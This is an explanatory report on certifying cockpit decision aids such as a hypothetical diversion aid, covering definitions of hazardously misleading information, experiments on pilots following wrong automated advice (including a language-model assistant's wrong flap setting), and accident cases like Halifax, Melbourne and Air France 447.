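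A resolution advisory is formally advice, because the pilot normally flies the manoeuvre. But pilots have no time to check it properly, and airlines train them to follow it at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. Manufacturers generally treat a wrong resolution advisory as a hazardous failure condition, one class higher than misleading terrain information on an airliner, and develop TCAS software to level B.

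The difference makes sense given what happens when a pilot obeys a false instruction. A false terrain warning makes the pilot climb, which is usually safe, but a false resolution advisory may send the aircraft towards another one that is already close. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 10,200 feet and another is crossing below it at 10,000 feet, but the second aircraft's transponder wrongly reports 10,300 feet. A TCAS unit that processes this report correctly would place the other aircraft 100 feet above and could tell the pilot to descend into its path.

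Researchers who simulate TCAS count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They also separate encounters that TCAS failed to resolve from those it induced, where the aircraft would have passed safely if the pilot had ignored the advice. This distinction would be useful for other decision aids too. For example, a diversion aid that sends a crew to a fogbound airfield does more harm if the crew would otherwise have gone somewhere safe.

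### A common test

The three sets of criteria differ in detail, but together they suggest a general test. Information is hazardously misleading if it meets four conditions:

1. It is wrong by more than a stated amount.
2. It looks valid to the crew.
3. No warning arrives in time for the crew to avoid the danger.
4. Following it would endanger the aircraft.

Whether information is hazardously misleading does not depend on whether the pilots would notice the error by themselves. Engineers can consider that afterwards, when they decide on a severity class and how much credit to allow for pilots catching the error. If they included it in the definition, they could conclude that an aid never produces hazardously misleading information because they expect pilots to catch its mistakes.

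The diversion aid's wrong recommendation meets the test for hazardously misleading information. The aid predicts a landing with 1,800 kg of fuel, but the headwind leaves only 1,300 kg. The natural threshold is final reserve fuel, the amount that should still be in the tanks on landing. This aircraft burns 50 kg a minute, so its 30-minute reserve is 1,500 kg. International rules already treat this amount as a safety limit by requiring a crew to declare a fuel emergency if they calculate that they will land with less at the nearest safe airfield.

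The prediction left a margin of 300 kg above the reserve. That margin works like an alert limit, although it changes with the airfield and the fuel on board. The error was 500 kg, so it exceeded the limit.

An aid could also calculate something like a protection level. Suppose it estimates that its flight time could be wrong by up to four minutes, or 200 kg of fuel. Since 200 kg is less than the 300 kg margin, it presents the airfield as suitable, and the crew gets hazardously misleading information. If it took account of the age of the wind forecast and widened its estimate to 12 minutes, or 600 kg, it would flag the airfield as doubtful. The method works only if the uncertainty estimate is trustworthy. Satellite navigation uses a network of ground stations to check the signals, and a diversion aid would need a comparable check, such as the wind that the aircraft measures in flight.

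### Writing the threshold

The FAA has a standard form for such requirements. In its template for new equipment orders, the FAA's *Guidance for the Preparation of a Technical Standard Order (TSO)* (2025), the writer fills in what kind of malfunction is dangerous, how severe it is and how severe a simple loss of the function would be. An entry for the diversion aid might read:

- Hazardously misleading information means that the aid recommends an airfield where the aircraft cannot land with final reserve fuel, or where the weather, the runway or a closure makes a safe landing impossible, and does not warn the crew while a safe alternative is still within reach.
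- A failure or error that results in hazardously misleading information is a hazardous failure condition.
- Loss of the function, with a clear indication to the crew, is a minor failure condition.

The warning is of no use once the aircraft has too little fuel to go elsewhere. Suppose a safe airfield lies 30 minutes away in the opposite direction from the one that the aid recommends. Of the 3,800 kg on board, the crew can burn 2,300 kg before reaching final reserve, which is enough for 46 minutes of flight. If they fly the wrong way for *t* minutes, they need another *t* minutes to return and 30 more to reach the safe airfield. Ignoring the wind, the limit is

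2*t* + 30 = 46, so *t* = 8 minutes.

The time to alert here is therefore eight minutes, compared with six seconds on a satellite-guided approach. If there were no other safe airfield from the start, the aid would have to warn the crew immediately, and the definition would need a separate line for that situation.

The hazardous class in the sample entry is only a starting point. The FAA also offers an alternative paragraph for equipment that has no standard minimum class, where the classification depends on the intended use in a specific aircraft. This could suit a diversion aid, because a wrong recommendation may be less severe over western Europe, where another airfield is often nearby, than over the Pacific. But a manufacturer could describe the intended use as "planning support" and argue for a lower class, even if crews use the aid to make the decision. The regulator would have to ask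 how crews will use the aid in practice.

### Advice without a single right answer

Engineers can measure a navigation error in metres because an aircraft has one true position, but the best airfield for a diversion is often a matter of judgement. With a sick passenger on board and two safe airfields in reach, one captain might choose the nearest runway and another might fly ten minutes further to a city with a better hospital, and neither would be wrong.

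A safety standard can avoid this problem by defining unacceptable answers instead of the best one. The sample entry requires the aid not to recommend an airfield that would leave the aircraft short of fuel or unable to land, but the aid need not agree with an expert captain. Experts who disagree about the best airfield will usually agree about which ones are unsafe, although they will dispute some cases near the limits.

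Omissions are harder to classify. If an aid lists two safe airfields and leaves out a third with better weather, the omission is a flaw in the service but not a hazard. An omission is hazardous if the aid reports that no suitable airfield is within reach when there is one, because the crew may then attempt a risky landing elsewhere. The sample entry already covers an aid that leaves out a fact that makes landing at an airfield unsafe, such as a closed runway, but it would need another line to cover a false report that no suitable airfield is within reach.

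A ranked list can mislead even when it contains the right answer, as when an aid puts a fogbound airfield first and a clear one third. A cautious standard would judge the aid by its top recommendation, because the aid presents that option as best and a busy crew is likely to consider it first. The order of the safe options below it would matter much less. A defender of the aid could object that the list still showed the crew a safe option.

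This approach suits an aid that answers a narrow question, but it works poorly for a conversational assistant that pilots can ask about anything, because nobody could list all its dangerous answers in advance. A developer could restrict such an assistant to questions for which engineers have defined the unacceptable answers, but that would remove much of its appeal.

### Wrong advice when nothing has failed

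If a standard for the diversion aid copied the terrain warning definition word for word, it would exclude the error in the example. The aid's computer calculated correctly but used an old wind forecast. The forecast is source data, which the FAA leaves out of its definition. In its 2012 and 2017 orders, the FAA also ties the severity class to a malfunction of the TAWS computer.

The exclusion is practical because the company that makes the computer doesn't control the altimeter or the GPS receiver, and other standards govern those devices and the terrain data. But the crew can hit the same hill whichever part is at fault. EASA's installation rules are broader. They cover the position sensors and displays as well as the computer, and they ask for a functional hazard assessment of the specific design. This broader scope is the better model for an aid whose advice depends heavily on outside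 data. Engineers can still divide responsibility between the aid and its data suppliers after they have classified the effect.

Some false inputs do not come from a fault in any component. If a pilot sets an altimeter for the wrong air pressure, it works correctly but reads too high or too low. In GPS spoofing, someone transmits false satellite signals, and a receiver working as designed may calculate a false position from them. In 2024 the FAA and EASA asked for a committee on terrain warning to resume work on these and other issues, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Terrain Awareness Warning System (TAWS)* (2024). Its tasks included finding out how well a typical system withstands spoofing, and whether the alert for descending too early could respond better to a wrongly set altimeter without causing more unwanted alerts. The FAA's 2012 order had already required Class C equipment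 to calculate an altitude that such a setting error can't affect.

An AI model can also be wrong when all its inputs are correct. Suppose a developer trains the diversion aid on past diversions, few of which involved small airfields in winter fog. The model may learn to prefer nearby airfields and give too little weight to a current fog report. No part has broken, and the software runs as written. By the usual definition, a failure condition can result from errors as well as failures, so engineers can classify this one. But they can't fix it by finding and correcting a faulty line of code, as they would an ordinary programming mistake.

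Terrain warning systems offer a partial precedent. The FAA distinguishes a false alert, which can result from a failure, from a nuisance alert, which occurs during a normal, safe procedure because of a design limitation. To control nuisance alerts, it requires manufacturers of Class A and B equipment to show that the system gives no alerts on nine real approaches, including difficult ones at Quito and Kathmandu. Manufacturers must also replay 13 accidents and show that the warning would have come early enough for the aircraft to clear the terrain, assuming that the pilot reacts after one second and pulls up gently.

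Developers of a diversion aid could replay past diversions in the same way. But they would learn less from a small set of cases about a learned model than about a terrain warning system, which applies explicit rules that engineers can inspect. A model might handle all 13 cases correctly and fail on a fourteenth that a person would consider similar.

A numerical requirement gives an idea of how many cases would be enough. Suppose, as before, that crews use the aid once in 1,000 flight hours, and assume that they follow every recommendation. To meet the hazardous target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the aid may give hazardously misleading advice in no more than

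10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ of its recommendations, or one in 10,000.

If a developer tests *n* independent cases and finds no dangerous recommendation, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases with no dangerous recommendation, and the catastrophic target would require three million. The cases must resemble the diversions that crews will face.

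Engineers do not normally assign a failure rate to software, but the developers of a learned model expect it to be wrong in some fraction of new situations even if they have built it well. The model resembles a navigation receiver with a known range of error, so an integrity requirement for each recommendation would be a sensible addition to the assurance level.

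## How often do pilots follow wrong advice in experiments?

If acting on a wrong recommendation from the diversion aid is hazardous, the target, on the invented figures used earlier, is for crews to follow no more than about one in 100 wrong recommendations. Experiments suggest that the actual rate is much higher. In those that counted how many pilots acted on bad advice, between four in ten and all of them did. The groups were small, and nobody designed the experiments to produce a rate for certification, but even these rough measurements are useful because they exceed the target by a factor of 40 or more.

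### A bad route around a storm

One of the earliest experiments tested advice much like that of a diversion aid. In the early 1990s, Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four problems in which they had to choose a new route because bad weather lay across the planned one. All the pilots could look up the same weather, winds and fuel figures, but ten pilots used each of three versions of the software. The first version only let them sketch a route. The second also let them ask the computer for a route that stayed within limits on turbulence and rain. The third had both features and automatically showed a suggested route at the start.

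The researchers deliberately included one problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, in which the automatic suggestion was poor. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged. The table shows how many pilots in each group of ten chose the computer's route.

| Problem | Computer's route | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
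|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local storm, north the obvious way round | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Best for time and fuel | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Slightly quicker, with some risk that the storm would spread | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Smith and colleagues stress that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the counts were only four pilots and one. A gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference. The gap in the first row is much less likely to be due to chance, but the computer's route in that case was acceptable. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a suggestion influences pilots' choices, but weaker evidence that it leads them into danger.

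The pilots who accepted the poor route were still checking. Nine of the ten who saw the automatic suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew a western route but rejected it because they found moderate turbulence on its last third. They then returned to the computer's route without examining the storms beside it as closely. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. The researchers concluded that "overreliance" was too shallow a label for this behaviour. This is a problem for pilot credit, because an assessor watching these pilots would have seen them consult the right displays and compare alternatives.

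The computer also prevented mistakes. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch a route from Oakland turned south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and added eight minutes. Three pilots in that group never looked at the winds. One unaided pilot planned a detour on the way to San Antonio that burned 24% more fuel than the sensible route. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) describes such aids as potentially brittle because their designers cannot anticipate every situation.

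### Automation bias and complacency

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in a 1998 study of airline cockpits, used the term "automation bias" for the errors people make when they use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of carefully seeking and processing information themselves. An error of commission is acting on a wrong cue, as when a crew diverts to a fogbound airfield because the aid recommends it. An error of omission is missing a problem, such as a fuel leak, because the aid gave no prompt.

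Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it has usually worked. A complacent crew does not open the weather report. But some of the pilots bound for San Antonio read the report and still gave the recommendation too much weight, so requiring crews to look at the raw data would not prevent every error.

In the 1998 study, pilots experienced with electronic cockpit displays flew simulator scenarios with planted automation failures. In one, the warning system reported an engine fire although the engine's other indications were normal. Later reviews usually report that every pilot who received the warning shut down the engine. When Mosier and colleagues asked the pilots how they had reached their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" supporting signs that had never appeared. If developers ask test pilots whether they cross-checked an aid, some of the answers will probably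 be wrong.

The pilots had reason to shut down the engine. They train to act promptly on fire warnings, an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, and waiting to confirm a real fire could be disastrous. The result therefore applies more to alarms than to recommendations that a crew has time to consider.

The same study is relevant to the argument that legal responsibility will make pilots check. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

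A second pilot may not help much. In later experiments, automation bias persisted in two-person crews despite improved displays and explicit training to verify the automation's actions, and crews also "remembered" signs of a fire that had not been present. Training students about automation bias itself did reduce their omission errors. An assessor who counts a second pilot as a safeguard should therefore ask whether that pilot checks the aid or also trusts it.

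### Comparisons with unaided people

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a test in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. When the aid failed to prompt them, the aided students responded correctly to about 59% of events, while the unaided students responded to about 97% of the same events. The aided students also followed wrong prompts that contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

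The students' instruments were in view the whole time, so having the raw data available was not enough to prevent omissions. *Automation* concludes that these came from having an aid rather than from a general tendency to complacency. It also reports that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder made a similar comparison with qualified pilots in 2001. Their 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with ice building up on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

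Accurate information from either the status display or the command display helped pilots. When the information was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those without one, and the difference was larger with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A diversion aid that names an airfield resembles the command display. One that showed only the fuel and weather at each airfield would be closer to the status display, and on this evidence its errors would do less harm.

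### A language model gives the wrong flap setting

In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues give what they call the first report of a language model's false answers contributing to simulated fatal accidents. Their 23 volunteers, mostly private pilots, flew a heavily loaded single-engine Beech G36 out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a simulated 39°C day. Hot, thin air reduces lift and engine power, so the pilots had little margin for error.

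Some pilots flew with LISA, an assistant that compares the state of the aircraft with past accidents and gives short, unprompted warnings. The other 11 had a chat assistant built on Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. It could search aircraft manuals, instructional videos and airport information, but it answered only when a pilot asked it a question.

On the first flight the engine produced too little power, and the pilots should have abandoned the take-off. All 11 pilots using the chat assistant took off and crashed, while 80% of the pilots using LISA avoided the accident. On the second flight the engine worked, but the pilots had to choose the safer runway despite an unfavourable wind and take off with the flaps up. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, so the correct setting went against habit.

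Only two pilots used the chat assistant on the second flight. It gave both of them the flap setting that suits a typical trainer, and both crashed. Arnold and colleagues write that the assistant "led directly" to these crashes, which is more than the numbers can show. Seven of the 11 pilots in the group failed the second flight. If the two who consulted the assistant were among them, five of the nine who ignored it failed as well. Had the advice made no difference, the chance that both of its users would be among the seven is

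(7 ÷ 11) × (6 ÷ 10) = 0.38, or 38%.

The advice probably did some harm, because the wrong setting reduced the aircraft's performance, but these pilots might have crashed anyway. The experiment had no group that flew without an assistant, and the researchers did not plant the error, so they could not control who received it.

How the error got past the pilots is better evidence than the count. Most of the pilots already assumed that some flap was right, and Arnold and colleagues write that the assistant's answer "put to rest" a pilot's doubts. Pilot credit treats the pilot's knowledge as a separate check on the aid. Here the pilots' habits and the model's answer both reflected ordinary training aircraft, so both were wrong in the same way. The correct setting was in a 419-page handbook that the pilots could consult while planning the flight.

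The other nine pilots had stopped using the assistant after the first flight, many of them frustrated by its long answers. Current models are far more capable than Claude 3 Opus and would probably get more of these questions right. Pilots would then have less reason to give up on the assistant, and more of them would still be using it when it made a mistake.

### Trials that planted no wrong advice

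Recent trials of cockpit assistants have mostly measured benefits. Stanford (2026) reports that engineers and US Air Force test pilots tried an AI system that finds relevant information in an emergency, first in a simulator and then on a Learjet. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a European trial that recorded pilots' decisions, workload and trust when flying an airliner alone. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have deliberately given qualified pilots wrong AI advice and published how many followed it. Two small studies offer indirect evidence.

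Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant from SafeTeam, an EU research project, in *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches*. Airlines want an aircraft to be at the right speed, on the right path and set up for landing by about 1,000 feet above the airfield. If it is not, the approach is unstable and the crew should "go around", which means breaking off the approach and making another attempt. When the assistant predicts an unstable approach, it displays "Stabilize" about four nautical miles from the runway.

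Five airline pilots flew 24 approaches in a simulator, and eight of the approaches were unstable. The prediction model flagged one of the eight, along with one stable approach. The pilots went around once, on the unstable approach that the model had flagged, and continued the other seven.

Those seven may not be errors of omission, because the assistant's display was off in some of the runs and pilots often continue an approach when they think a deviation is brief and under control. The pilot who did go around reported already starting to make that decision when the message appeared.

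The questionnaires gave a more worrying result. On a scale from 1 to 11, pilots rated their awareness of the situation at an average of 9.6 with the assistant on and 8.2 with it off. Beller and colleagues count this statistically significant rise as a tentative benefit. But the prediction model missed seven of the eight unstable approaches, so the pilots may have felt better informed than they were. The analysis used only four pilots' ratings, too few to tell whether the pilots were more aware or falsely reassured.

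Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, studied a system that goes further than a decision aid. After a warning of high engine oil temperature, it worked through the engine shutdown checklist by itself, pausing five to ten seconds before each action so that the pilot could intervene. Four professional pilots, two of them military, each flew six or eight scenarios at Cranfield University, alone in the cockpit as if their colleague had fallen ill, and were then interviewed. The researchers did not measure how many errors the pilots caught.

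The pilots were wary of the system and put off flying tasks to watch it. One worried about whether it would "move the right switch", and another was uncomfortable that "no one is cross checking". One pilot found that the checklist moved on too fast to monitor, while another warned that longer pauses would draw attention away from almost everything else. The system also failed to set the remaining engine to maximum continuous thrust before it shut down the faulty one, and the aircraft drifted from its assigned altitude. One pilot pointed this out in the interview, but pilots get credit only for correcting an error in time.

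### What makes pilots more likely to follow bad advice?

Advice seems to do more harm when it comes before the pilot has thought about the problem. In the storm experiment, pilots who sketched their own route had to choose it one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the map, saw how close the direct route came to the storm and allowed for the forecast being wrong. Pilots who were shown the computer's route mostly judged it on a map of the whole country, where it looked fine. Designers of a diversion aid could have the crew name an airfield before the aid shows its own choice. A crew short of time might resent the extra step, and it would not prevent every mistake, since one pilot who sketched a route to San Antonio chose the same bad gap without help.

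In laboratory monitoring tests, people also tend to miss more failures when automation has been consistently reliable than when its reliability has varied. Conversely, one bad flight was enough to put most pilots off the chat assistant at Telluride. Making an aid more reliable reduces the number of wrong recommendations, but it may raise the share of them that pilots accept. If the diversion aid's error rate fell tenfold, from one in 100 to one in 1,000, while the share of errors that crews followed rose from 20% to 60%, the rate of dangerous diversions would fall only about threefold.

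Raw data protects the crew only if they have time to use it. The students could check a recommendation against reliable instruments at a glance, but the Telluride pilots would have needed minutes to find a flap setting in their 419-page handbook. For the diversion aid, displaying the wind measured in flight beside the forecast wind would be a more realistic safeguard than providing the full weather file.

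The evidence on time pressure and workload is mostly indirect. A SafeTeam pilot said that a vague message adds about three seconds during a busy approach, because the pilot has to work out which value is wrong. The Cranfield pilots described having to choose between flying and monitoring. Pressure probably makes checking worse, but removing it does not eliminate the problem. The pilots planning a route to San Antonio had time to draw and compare several routes, and four of the ten who saw the automatic suggestion still accepted it.

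### Do explanations help?

Pilots generally want an aid to explain its recommendations. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, who wanted to know the reasons for a system's recommendation, especially when it differed from their own view. The SafeTeam pilots wanted the assistant to indicate whether the problem was speed, path or something else.

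Neither study tested whether explanations help pilots reject wrong advice, and research outside aviation gives reason to doubt that they do. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was correct. A fluent explanation for choosing a fogbound airfield could have the same effect on a tired crew.

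The content of the explanation probably matters. "This airfield is closest and has a long runway" supports the recommendation, but both statements can be true while fog has closed the airfield. "Wind forecast six hours old" gives the crew something to check and a reason to check it. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), calls for AI systems to offer options instead of a single answer, and to show how they selected the options and how confident they are. This is sensible, although nobody seems to have tested it with planted errors. A confidence figure would help only if it fell when the advice was wrong.

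Pilots' opinions are a poor guide to whether they need help monitoring automation. When Zhang and colleagues asked about difficulties in monitoring current automation, the pilots reported none, and the question irritated some of them. The researchers advise caution about these answers because much research has found the opposite. The same caution should apply when a manufacturer asks a panel of pilots whether crews would notice a wrong recommendation.

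### From the simulator to the airline

Even the best of these experiments are too small to give a precise rate. If four of ten pilots accept a bad route, the true rate among similar pilots could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, with 95% confidence. Showing that crews follow fewer than one wrong recommendation in 100 would take about 300 independent trials in which nobody followed one. Pilots who discover one planted error will look out for the next, so each pilot can provide only one or two trials before becoming suspicious. The test would therefore need a few hundred qualified pilots, many times more than took part in any experiment described here.

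It is also hard to say whether laboratory rates overstate or understate how often pilots follow bad advice in service. Pilots in a simulator risk nothing by trusting the computer, and they may assume that the researchers have given them a working system. Both would raise the rate. But experimenters plant errors far more often than a certified aid should make them, and volunteers who know they are in a study are probably more alert than a crew at the end of a night flight. An airline pilot might also use the diversion aid for years before it makes a dangerous mistake, and no simulator session can reproduce such long experience of good advice.

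Pilots can also trust an aid too little. One inexperienced pilot at Telluride deliberately ignored LISA's warnings and then blamed it for not preventing the accidents, although every pilot who flew with LISA completed the second flight safely. False alarms encourage distrust and can also do direct harm. A SafeTeam pilot pointed out that a crew searching for a nonexistent fault might let another value drift out of limits. ECA and IFALPA therefore argue for "calibrated trust", in which pilots rely on a system as much as its actual abilities justify.

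A fair test has to measure how often pilots reject sound advice as well as how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose the diversion aid makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them dangerous. A crew that rejects nine of the ten but also rejects 5% of the 990 sound ones turns down about 50 good airfields to avoid nine bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where the crew goes instead. If a trial included only wrong advice, a pilot who switched the aid off would get a perfect score, because the trial could not count rejections of sound advice.

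## What do accidents show about information labelled advisory?

Accident investigators study real flights rather than simulator sessions, but they rarely examine flights on which the crew caught the error or the error did no harm. Accidents therefore can't show what share of wrong advice pilots follow. However, one clear fatal case is enough to show that information can cause deaths even when it is labelled advisory.

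### Weather radar that looked one minute old

Nexrad is the American network of ground-based weather radars. Companies combine images from many radars into a mosaic and send it to pilots of small aircraft, who view it on a tablet or built-in display. Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* describes the mosaic as suitable for long-range planning, such as deciding well in advance which side of a storm system to pass, but not for picking a way between storms.

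The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued a safety alert in 2012 because it was concerned that some pilots might be using old weather radar images, according to AIN's *NTSB Issues Safety Alert for Nexrad Users* (2012). The display shows each image's age, but counts it from when the provider created the mosaic. The radar measurements are older because they take time to collect and deliver, and the provider creates a new mosaic only at intervals.

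The NTSB cited two fatal accidents in which radar images marked as one minute old were as much as five to eight minutes behind the real weather, according to ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar*. The pilots' association AOPA reports that in one of them the displayed conditions were six, seven and almost eight minutes old.

A storm moving at 45 knots travels less than one nautical mile in a minute, but six in eight minutes, so an eight-minute-old image shows it six miles from its current position. The danger of that error depends on how the pilot uses the image. It hardly matters to a pilot who stays 20 miles away, but a pilot aiming for a ten-mile gap between two storms could fly into one of them.

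Nothing had to malfunction for this to happen. The age on the display was correct for the mosaic, but pilots could easily mistake it for the age of the weather. This is a warning for designers of decision aids. Displaying the age of the weather report is an obvious safeguard for the diversion aid, but a similar safeguard in these aircraft made old data look recent.

The accidents are weaker evidence about reliance, because although the pilots had the images in front of them, nobody can know whether they would have turned back if the images had been current. In its alert, the NTSB warned pilots about the delay and reminded them to get a thorough weather briefing before departure, which leaves pilots to allow for the error themselves. The UK CAA goes further and bans the use of flight bag applications for tactical weather avoidance.

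### The previous flight's weight

Before take-off, a crew needs to know how much thrust to set and at what speed to raise the nose. Both depend on the aircraft's weight. Many crews calculate them on a laptop or tablet and copy the results into the aircraft's systems by hand, so the computer is a decision aid.

On 14 October 2004, an MK Airlines Boeing 747 freighter tried to take off from Halifax, Nova Scotia, with far too little thrust. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and crashed, killing all seven people on board. In *Aviation Investigation Report A04H0004*, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) traced the error to a program called the Boeing Laptop Tool.

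When a crew member opened the program, it still held the data from the previous take-off, at Bradley in Connecticut, where the aircraft had weighed 240 tonnes. The aircraft now weighed about 354 tonnes. The TSB believes that someone opened the program's weight and balance page and then returned to the take-off performance page. This replaced the planned weight with the Bradley figure, and the user pressed "calculate" without noticing.

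| Take-off figure | Calculated from the Bradley weight | Correct for the actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Engine pressure ratio (a measure of thrust) | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Speed at which to raise the nose | 129 knots | 162 knots |
| Safe speed for the initial climb | 137 knots | 172 knots |

Lift increases with the square of speed. At 129 knots, the wings produce (129 ÷ 162)², or about 63%, of the lift they would produce at 162 knots at the same angle of attack.

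Investigators had no cockpit voice recording, so they worked out the sequence by elimination. Of the weights the crew might plausibly have used, only the Bradley weight matched the speed and thrust on the flight data recorder.

American and European guidance classified the program as Type B, which needed operational approval but not design approval. The airline's regulator, in Ghana, had no record of granting operational approval. Under the same guidance, such systems should not provide "false or hazardously misleading information", and someone should evaluate the effects of undetected errors. MK Airlines had this guidance when it introduced the program.

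The program worked as designed. The airline's 46-page manual mentioned twice that the weight would be overwritten, but a later two-page notice explained this only in the loadmasters' instructions, not the pilots'. The TSB found that the airline had no formal training and testing on the program, and that the user was probably not fully familiar with it.

The airline relied on two checks. The captain was supposed to repeat the calculation, and the pilots were to compare the speeds with a chart. The chart would have shown that the speed for raising the nose was 160 knots, not 129. The TSB concluded that the pilots did not make this comparison and most likely skipped the independent calculation too. Fatigue probably contributed. The first officer had left his hotel in Luxembourg more than 21 hours before the crash.

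The program could also print a card that included the weight used to calculate the figures. Managers considered using the printed card and discussed the risk of copying errors, but they kept the airline's handwritten card. A crew member could therefore write the correct weight from the flight plan next to speeds for a much lighter aircraft, and the card would look right.

### One wrong digit at Melbourne

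On 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board had an accident while leaving Melbourne for Dubai. Its performance software was Type B, as at Halifax, and ran on a laptop that needed no airworthiness approval. But the regulator in the United Arab Emirates had approved the software's use after a six-month trial, and both pilots had trained on it. A defender of the current rules could blame Halifax on a tired crew using an unapproved program, but could not explain Melbourne that way.

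The first officer typed a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. In *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes what happened at each later check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Captain reviews the entries on the laptop | Missed the error, probably because of distractions in the cockpit |
| Pilots compare the laptop's weight aloud with the one in the aircraft's flight management system | Omitted |
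| Pilots compare the figures entered in the aircraft with those copied onto the flight plan | Matched, because both came from the wrong calculation |
| First officer reads out the weight used in the calculation | Said 326.9, then "corrected" it to 362.9 and changed the flight plan |
| Pilots compare a reference speed from the laptop with the aircraft's own figure | Captain accepted 265 knots against 225, although the limit was a difference of 2 |

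The crew were not in a hurry, and the aircraft left the gate seven minutes early. When the first officer tried to lift off, the tail struck the runway. The captain selected full thrust, and the aircraft lifted off beyond the end of the runway. It hit a light and several antennas before climbing away, and later landed safely. The ATSB thought the consequences would probably have been much worse without the extra thrust.

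The take-off weights and speeds that these pilots saw in normal operations varied so widely that figures with an error of 100 tonnes did not look strange to them. A large error is therefore not always one of the "obvious failures" that manufacturers may expect crews to discover.

In both accidents, the crew's last chance was to notice that the aircraft was accelerating too slowly, but no instrument showed them what acceleration they needed. In 2006 the TSB recommended that regulators require airliners to carry a system that warns of inadequate take-off performance. Almost 20 years later, TSB (2026) rated the response "Satisfactory in Part" and closed the file.

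### Air France 447 and the flight director

A flight director gives continuous advice by moving two bars on the attitude display, which show how far the pilot should pitch and bank to follow the selected path. When the autopilot is off, the pilot can follow the bars or ignore them. Unlike the laptops, the flight director is installed equipment that regulators certify with the aircraft.

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute the aircraft was entering a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

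The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings became inconsistent, then came back several times without any action by the crew. Four seconds before the main stall warning, they returned in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The pilots never mentioned the change of mode. French investigators calculated that the bars could then have prompted the pilot to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up, when he needed to lower it to recover.

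The investigators thought the flight director probably influenced him, but they could not establish how much. In their list of causes, they wrote only that the bars may have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate. This was one of several possible reasons they gave for why the crew did not respond to the stall warning. Others included a lack of stall training and the possibility that the crew had mistaken the stall for flying too fast.

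Other evidence also limits how much of the accident the flight director can explain. The pilot pulled the nose up as soon as he took control, and at one point the bars directed him to lower it. The investigators had difficulty reconstructing exactly what the bars had shown. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight directors off, but the crew never called for that procedure. The investigators questioned whether the bars should reappear automatically, since their return implies that they are valid.

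The investigators also found that the accident did not support the assumptions about pilot behaviour behind the classification of lost airspeed as major. EASA's test pilots then reassessed the failure in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the major rating, but test pilots assessing a known failure are a poor guide to how a surprised crew would respond at night. EASA also banned one model of airspeed probe from the A330 and A340 and proposed tougher standards for flight in ice crystals, which should make the failure rarer without making pilots better at handling it.

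### Pilot credit on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a control function, not advice, but they are relevant because Boeing had claimed pilot credit. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, and 346 people died. Boeing had classed unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately and follow the runaway stabilizer procedure. Its simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning and messages about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings.

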